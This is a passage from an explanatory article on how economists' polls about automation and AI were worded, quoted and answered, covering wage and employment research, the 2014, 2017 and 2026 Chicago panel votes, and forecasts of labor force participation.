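*change in a group's wage = gain from higher productivity, shared by all groups − loss from the group's task displacement*

Groups with more task displacement had much worse wage growth, and this accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure. The relationship held after controls for weaker unions, market power and other kinds of technology.

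This approach avoids some of the problems with using occupations. When a car plant installs welding robots, men without degrees who would have become welders look for work as drivers or warehouse hands, which lowers pay in those jobs too. Their group's pay falls behind even if the national share of drivers hardly changes.

A newer paper, *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025), adds another source of loss. Some workers earn a rent, which is pay above what they could get elsewhere, and employers have the most to gain from automating those jobs. Take a welder who earns $30 an hour and whose next best job pays $20. A robot that does the work for $25 an hour saves the company $5, but the welder loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980, a fifth of it through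 lost rents. They also estimate that such inefficient automation canceled 60% to 90% of the productivity gains that automation would otherwise have brought.

These results are strong evidence that automation was central to the wage gap between groups of workers. The wage statement, however, was about the level of the median wage over ten years, which can rise even as the gap widens if the shared gain in productivity is large enough. If automation raised productivity only slightly, that would help explain why the workers who lost out got so little compensation. But then most of the productivity growth must have come from other sources, and it is unclear why that growth did not raise the median either.

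### Fewer better offers

Only Autor, who mentioned unions, touched on the balance of power between workers and employers. Engbom and colleagues think this balance explains about a third of the slowdown in wage growth since 1980. They study average rather than median wages, over four decades.

Many people get raises by moving to an employer that pays more. To measure how often this happens, the three economists compared the wages of everyone in work with the wages of people just hired from outside work. If workers regularly receive better offers, most of them should earn well above a typical starting wage. In the basic version of their model:

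*share of all workers below a given wage = F ÷ (1 + κ × (1 − F))*

F is the share of new hires who start below a given wage, and κ (kappa) is the average number of chances to move up that a worker gets between setbacks such as layoffs. At the median starting wage, F is 0.5. If workers get two chances between setbacks, 25% of all workers earn less than this wage; if they get one, 33% do. In the US data, the wages of new hires and of all workers moved closer together, and the estimated rate of better outside offers fell by 51% between 1982–1991 and 2012–2021.

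Job offers to employed workers fell most in states where fewer employers had come to dominate the labor market and where more workers had signed noncompete agreements, which bar them from joining a rival. Weaker demand for labor, from automation or anything else, does not seem to explain the drop, because it should also have hurt people without jobs, and their chances of finding one declined only modestly. With fewer outside offers to match, companies could also pay their existing workers less, which accounts for about two-thirds of the estimated effect on wages.

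The estimate of one-third is not very firm. It is based on a loss of 0.68 percentage points of wage growth a year, close to the top of the 0.19 to 0.71 range that different assumptions produce. The low end would explain only about a tenth of the slowdown. According to McKay (2026), in *What explains the broken rungs on the U.S. job ladder?*, there are also no reliable figures on how the use of noncompetes has changed, so the study uses their recent prevalence instead.

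Niklas Engbom told McKay that this explanation was complementary to changes in technology and trade. A panelist who accepted it could still have agreed or disagreed with the wage statement, depending on how many causes they thought could be "central".

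## How the poll was quoted, and what economists said when asked again

People who quoted the poll gave different numbers depending on which of its two charts they looked at. The Washington Examiner's *Economists*, a news report written when the poll was new, used raw shares. It reported that more than three-quarters of the panel agreed with the employment statement and one-third agreed with the wage statement. Its figure for disagreement with the wage statement, just under a fifth, leaves out Angus Deaton, who disagreed strongly.

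The newspaper's opening line, that robots "aren't coming for our jobs, but they're probably lowering our wages," went further than the votes. The panel had voted on automation's past effects, not its future ones, and agreement from a third of the members is weak support for "probably".

### Autor at Jackson Hole

David Autor cited the poll's weighted shares in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, a paper he presented in August 2014 at the Kansas City Fed's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that commentators exaggerate how far machines replace people, because much of what workers know is tacit and hard to turn into instructions. He took the poll as a sign that anxiety about automation had nevertheless returned, even among economists.

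He wrote that 88% of the economists in the poll had agreed with the employment statement and that 43% "of those polled" had agreed with the wage statement. Both figures are shares of confidence points, not of people. His bar chart for the wage statement also swaps two labels, showing 4% disagreeing and 24% disagreeing strongly, whereas the votes on the Clark Center page give 24% and 4%. The total of 28% is right, but the chart makes the opposition look much stronger than it was, since only Deaton disagreed strongly.

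Autor called the results "stunning" and inferred that a plurality of mainstream economists had accepted, at least tentatively, that a decade of technological progress had left the median worker no better off, and possibly worse off. In a footnote, he disclosed that he sat on the panel, but not that he had agreed with the wage statement.

A panelist could agree with the wage statement and still think that technology had made the median worker better off. Suppose new technology raises output per hour by 14% but the median wage by only 4%, because most of the gain goes to owners and highly paid staff. Trade then lowers the median wage by 4%, which leaves it flat. Technology would be a central reason why the median wage fell so far behind productivity, even though it had raised that wage by 4%.

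Autor's word "accepted" also suggests that economists had changed their minds, but he said he knew of no comparable survey from ten years earlier. He also pointed out that technology is hard to separate from the other causes. Computers made it easier to move production abroad, and foreign competition then weakened unions. A panelist who blames computers for offshoring will find technology more "central" than one who counts it as trade.

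Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, then used the poll in *Will robots take our jobs?* (Vardi, 2016), an article for the World Economic Forum with a more alarmed tone. He asked whether automation was the main cause of the economic decline of working Americans, and cited the wage vote as evidence, with 43% agreeing and "only 28 percent" disagreeing. His description of the poll follows Autor's so closely that he probably took it from Autor's paper.

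In an article largely about mass unemployment, Vardi introduced the poll as one about employment and earnings but left out the vote on employment. Including it would not have weakened his case much, because the panel had voted only on automation's past effects, and he was arguing that automation might be close to a tipping point after which those effects would be a poor guide.

### A forecast from the same winter

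Pew Research Center and Elon University did ask about the future, in a survey that ran from 25 November 2013 to 13 January 2014 and closed six weeks before the panel voted. Pew published the results in August 2014 in *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Smith, Anderson and Rainie, 2014). They asked whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 people who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

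Much of the difference between this and the panel's vote of 34 to one may come from asking about the future instead of the past, though it can look like a disagreement between economists and technologists.

The two groups were also very different. Pew and Elon invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public, partly through mailing lists. About a fifth of respondents gave research science as their main area of interest in the internet, and a third chose "other". Smith and colleagues warned that the results could not be generalized to any wider population.

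Retellings of the Pew survey also lost some detail. Frick (2014), in *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*, gave the number of experts as 2,551, the number who answered at least one of the survey's eight questions. McKinsey's *Automation, jobs, and the future of work* (2014) described the experts as almost evenly split on whether the technology would displace "a significant number of jobs". That is a weaker claim than the one they were asked about, because a technology can displace millions of jobs and create even more.

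By 2025, US employers had roughly 20 million more jobs than at the start of 2014. This makes the 52% look right, but it does not settle the matter, because nobody knows how many of those jobs would have existed without the technology. Abhijit Banerjee raised this problem in 2014.

### The panel looks ahead in 2017

The IGM Forum asked its US and European panels questions about the future in September 2017, according to the ESA National Economic Panel's *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017). One statement was that, if labor market institutions and job training stayed the same, robots and AI would probably cause a substantial rise in long-term unemployment in advanced countries.

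In the Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, 16 of the 42 US panel members agreed, 12 were uncertain and nine disagreed. When votes are weighted by confidence, 43% agreed, 31% were uncertain and 26% disagreed.

Twelve of the 16 who agreed had also agreed in 2014 that automation had not reduced employment. More generally, of the 34 panelists who had taken the reassuring view of the past, 28 gave an opinion on the 2017 statement. They split almost evenly:

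| View in 2017 on a substantial rise in long-term unemployment | Panelists who had agreed with the employment statement in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Agree | 12 |
| Uncertain | 8 |
| Disagree | 8 |

So anyone who quoted the 88% from the 2014 vote as reassurance about the future would have misjudged what most of the same economists expected.

Those 12 pairs of votes are consistent, because total employment can hold up while some people stay out of work for years. Michael Greenstone, one of the 12, wrote that the key was the length of the adjustment, and cited Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on robots. Daron Acemoglu was uncertain, because he thought AI and more mature robots could have different effects from the industrial robots he had studied. Autor disagreed, seeing no evidence so far that "this time is different".

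The condition about institutions and training probably pushed some people toward agreement. Larry Samuelson agreed but added that retraining could greatly reduce the effect. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin, who was on the European panel, complained on the Clark Center page that ruling out such responses "loads the question in direction of unemployment". The European panel was divided as well, with nearly a quarter uncertain, according to Chicago Booth Review's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?*

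Australian economists were much less worried. The Economic Society of Australia put the same statement to its panel a month later, changing only "advanced countries" to Australia, and 19 of the 33 who replied (58%) disagreed. In *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'*, Jeff Borland compared this with 21% in the United States. The American figure includes five people who gave no view, but excluding them raises it only to 24%. Borland suggested that the Americans had taken the condition about institutions more seriously, and that Australians were more optimistic because they had not been through the Great Recession.

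The other 2017 statement was that the benefits of robots and AI would be large enough that they "could be used to compensate" the workers who lose wages. In the United States 33 panelists agreed, none disagreed and four were uncertain, for a weighted agreement of 89%. Many of the 33 added that they did not expect the workers to be compensated. Deaton agreed strongly, with confidence 10, and commented, "Not that they will." Sapienza and Zingales had described this habit of answering a question exactly as worded. In Australia, Borland thought that most of those who disagreed did so because they doubted that anyone would pay the compensation, although the statement was only that the benefits could cover it.

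### What the panel expects of AI

Economists polled about AI since then have mostly not predicted mass unemployment. Ilzetzki and Jain (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*, found that most of a panel of European economists thought AI was unlikely to affect employment rates in rich countries over the following decade, though most also reported great uncertainty. In a later poll, the Clark Center asked its European panel whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in the United States and Western Europe within ten years. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics answered that neither theory nor data gave much evidence that automation raises unemployment in the long run. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote that "history is not necessarily a guide this time."

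In May 2026, the US panel voted on a similar statement, that the use of AI over the next ten years would "lead to a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries". The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reported that, in the weighted results, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 9% agreed and 25% disagreed, including 2% who disagreed strongly.

The panel was more willing to predict damage to pay, with 51% agreeing that AI would harm the earning potential of "substantial numbers of high-skilled workers", 36% uncertain and 13% disagreeing. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) described the 51% as "more than half". That is correct when answers are weighted by confidence, but four of the 45 members had not answered, so those who agreed may well have been a minority of the panel. The clearest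 result was that 69% agreed AI would make the returns to investing in education substantially more uncertain.

The statements on pay and education repeated the wording of a 2023 poll, so the comments are easy to compare. In 2023 Acemoglu wrote on the Clark Center page that it was unclear whether AI would succeed at highly skilled workers' tasks, and that the evidence so far suggested it had not. In 2026 he was still uncertain but made an exception for coding, where he no longer called the evidence scant. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth was more skeptical, writing that the early empirical work showed no sign of harm to high-skilled pay.

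Thirty-five of the 45 panel members in May 2026 had also been on the panel in 2014. Seven of them left comments on the unemployment statement that are worth comparing with their earlier votes. The 2026 comments are on the Clark Center page and are summarized here.

| Panelist | 2014: automation has not reduced US employment | 2017: robots and AI will substantially raise long-term unemployment | 2026: comment on AI and unemployment |
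|---|---|---|---|
| Edlin | No opinion | Did not answer | Too early to know. Past innovations did not raise it, but this time could be different |
| Hart | Agree | Agree | Substantial dislocation, but people will find other jobs |
| Hoynes | Disagree | Uncertain | More confident that inequality will rise than that unemployment will |
| Judd | Agree | Agree | Many workers will lose pay and older ones may retire early |
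| Kaplan | Agree | Agree | Productivity will lead to more employment over time |
| Maskin | Agree | Agree | Many jobs will go, and the number of new ones is unknown |
| Samuelson | Agree | Agree | Many types of job will go and many new ones will probably appear, as before |

Oliver Hart, Steven Kaplan and Samuelson still made roughly the same arguments as in 2014. Eric Maskin and Aaron Edlin were less willing to assume that the future would resemble the past. Hilary Hoynes, the only panelist who had thought that automation reduced employment, also did not forecast a surge in unemployment, but she expected wages to fall at the lower end. Nancy Stokey, who had made the boldest argument in 2014, and Banerjee, who had made the best objection to it, did not answer.

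### Job loss without unemployment

Kenneth Judd's remark about early retirement points to a problem with the 2026 statement, since people who give up looking for work drop out of the unemployment rate:

*unemployment rate = people looking for work ÷ (people with jobs + people looking for work)*

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 60 have jobs and three are looking for one. The unemployment rate is 4.8% (3/63) and the participation rate is 63%. Then AI eliminates five of the jobs. If the five people who lost them all look for work, unemployment rises to 12.7% (8/63) and participation stays at 63%. If none of them looks for work, unemployment rises only to 5.2% (3/58), but participation falls to 58%.

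Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth wrote in 2026 that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered labor force participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation was more likely. Several Europeans had made the same point in earlier polls. Elias Papaioannou of London Business School, for example, was unsure about unemployment but firmly expected participation to fall.

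José Scheinkman of Columbia also expected AI to raise unemployment where wages are rigid, and wages to stagnate or fall elsewhere. An economist could therefore predict a great deal of harm to workers and still disagree with the unemployment statement. Some of the 25% who disagreed in May 2026 may have expected such harm.

### Why the votes do not form a trend

Comparing the polls may not show whether economists have become more worried. The weighted share that took the pessimistic side rose from 4% in 2014 to 43% in 2017, then fell to 9% in 2026 while AI improved enormously.

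The wording is a better explanation:

| | 2014 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Automation | Robots and AI | AI |
| Period | The past | The future, no end date | The next ten years |
| Place | United States | Advanced countries | Advanced countries |
| Outcome | Employment | Number of long-term unemployed | Unemployment rate |
| Size of effect | Any reduction | Substantial | Substantial |
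| Condition | None | Institutions and training fixed | None |
| Pessimistic answer | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

The word "substantial" may also have changed its meaning. In 2017 each panelist could decide what it meant. Since September 2022 it has had an official definition, an effect "large enough that it would make a difference that matters for the behavior involved", according to the Clark Center's *European Economic Experts Panel*. The definition helps but includes no number, so one economist might call a rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% substantial, while another might not use the word unless unemployment reached 8%.

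### Asking for numbers

A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026 avoids some of these problems. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public.

Respondents considered three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow one, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarizes it, AI is a capable assistant to humans. In the rapid one, it surpasses human performance on many cognitive and physical tasks. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the economists gave an average probability of 47% to the moderate scenario, which falls between these two. They also forecast what would happen to the economy if a given scenario came true.

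Without assuming any scenario, the median respondent in every group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares this with the 2.0% medium-run and 1.7% long-run growth that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict. In the rapid scenario, the experts' forecast rose to around 4%.

The economists' forecasts for labor force participation, which InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports, bear more directly on Hurst's point:

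| | Participation rate |
|---|---|
| Actual, 2025 | 62.6% |
| 2050, slow AI progress | 59.2% |
| 2050, moderate AI progress | 57.0% |
| 2050, rapid AI progress | 55.0% |

Labor force participation falls by 3.4 percentage points even with slow progress, and the aging of the population would account for much of that. Rapid progress lowers it by another 4.2 points, which would be about 11 million people in today's adult population. A loss of work this large might not show up at all in an agree-or-disagree vote on the unemployment rate.

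The economists were far from sure of these numbers. In the rapid scenario, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was 45.5% to 61.0%. The top of that range is a little below today's rate, while the bottom would mean that more than half of adults were neither working nor looking for work. An economist on the Chicago panel with such a wide range would probably have voted "uncertain".

Scenarios also help locate a disagreement. Suppose Ann thinks rapid AI progress has a 10% chance of happening and would lower participation by ten points, while Ben thinks it has a 50% chance and would lower participation by only two. Each expects an average loss of one point (0.1 × 10 and 0.5 × 2), so they might well vote the same way. Yet they disagree about both the technology and its economic effects, and news of an AI breakthrough should alarm Ann much more than Ben.

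Karger and colleagues found from the answers that the experts' disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. If that also holds for the Chicago panel, faster progress in AI will not by itself bring its members' views closer together.
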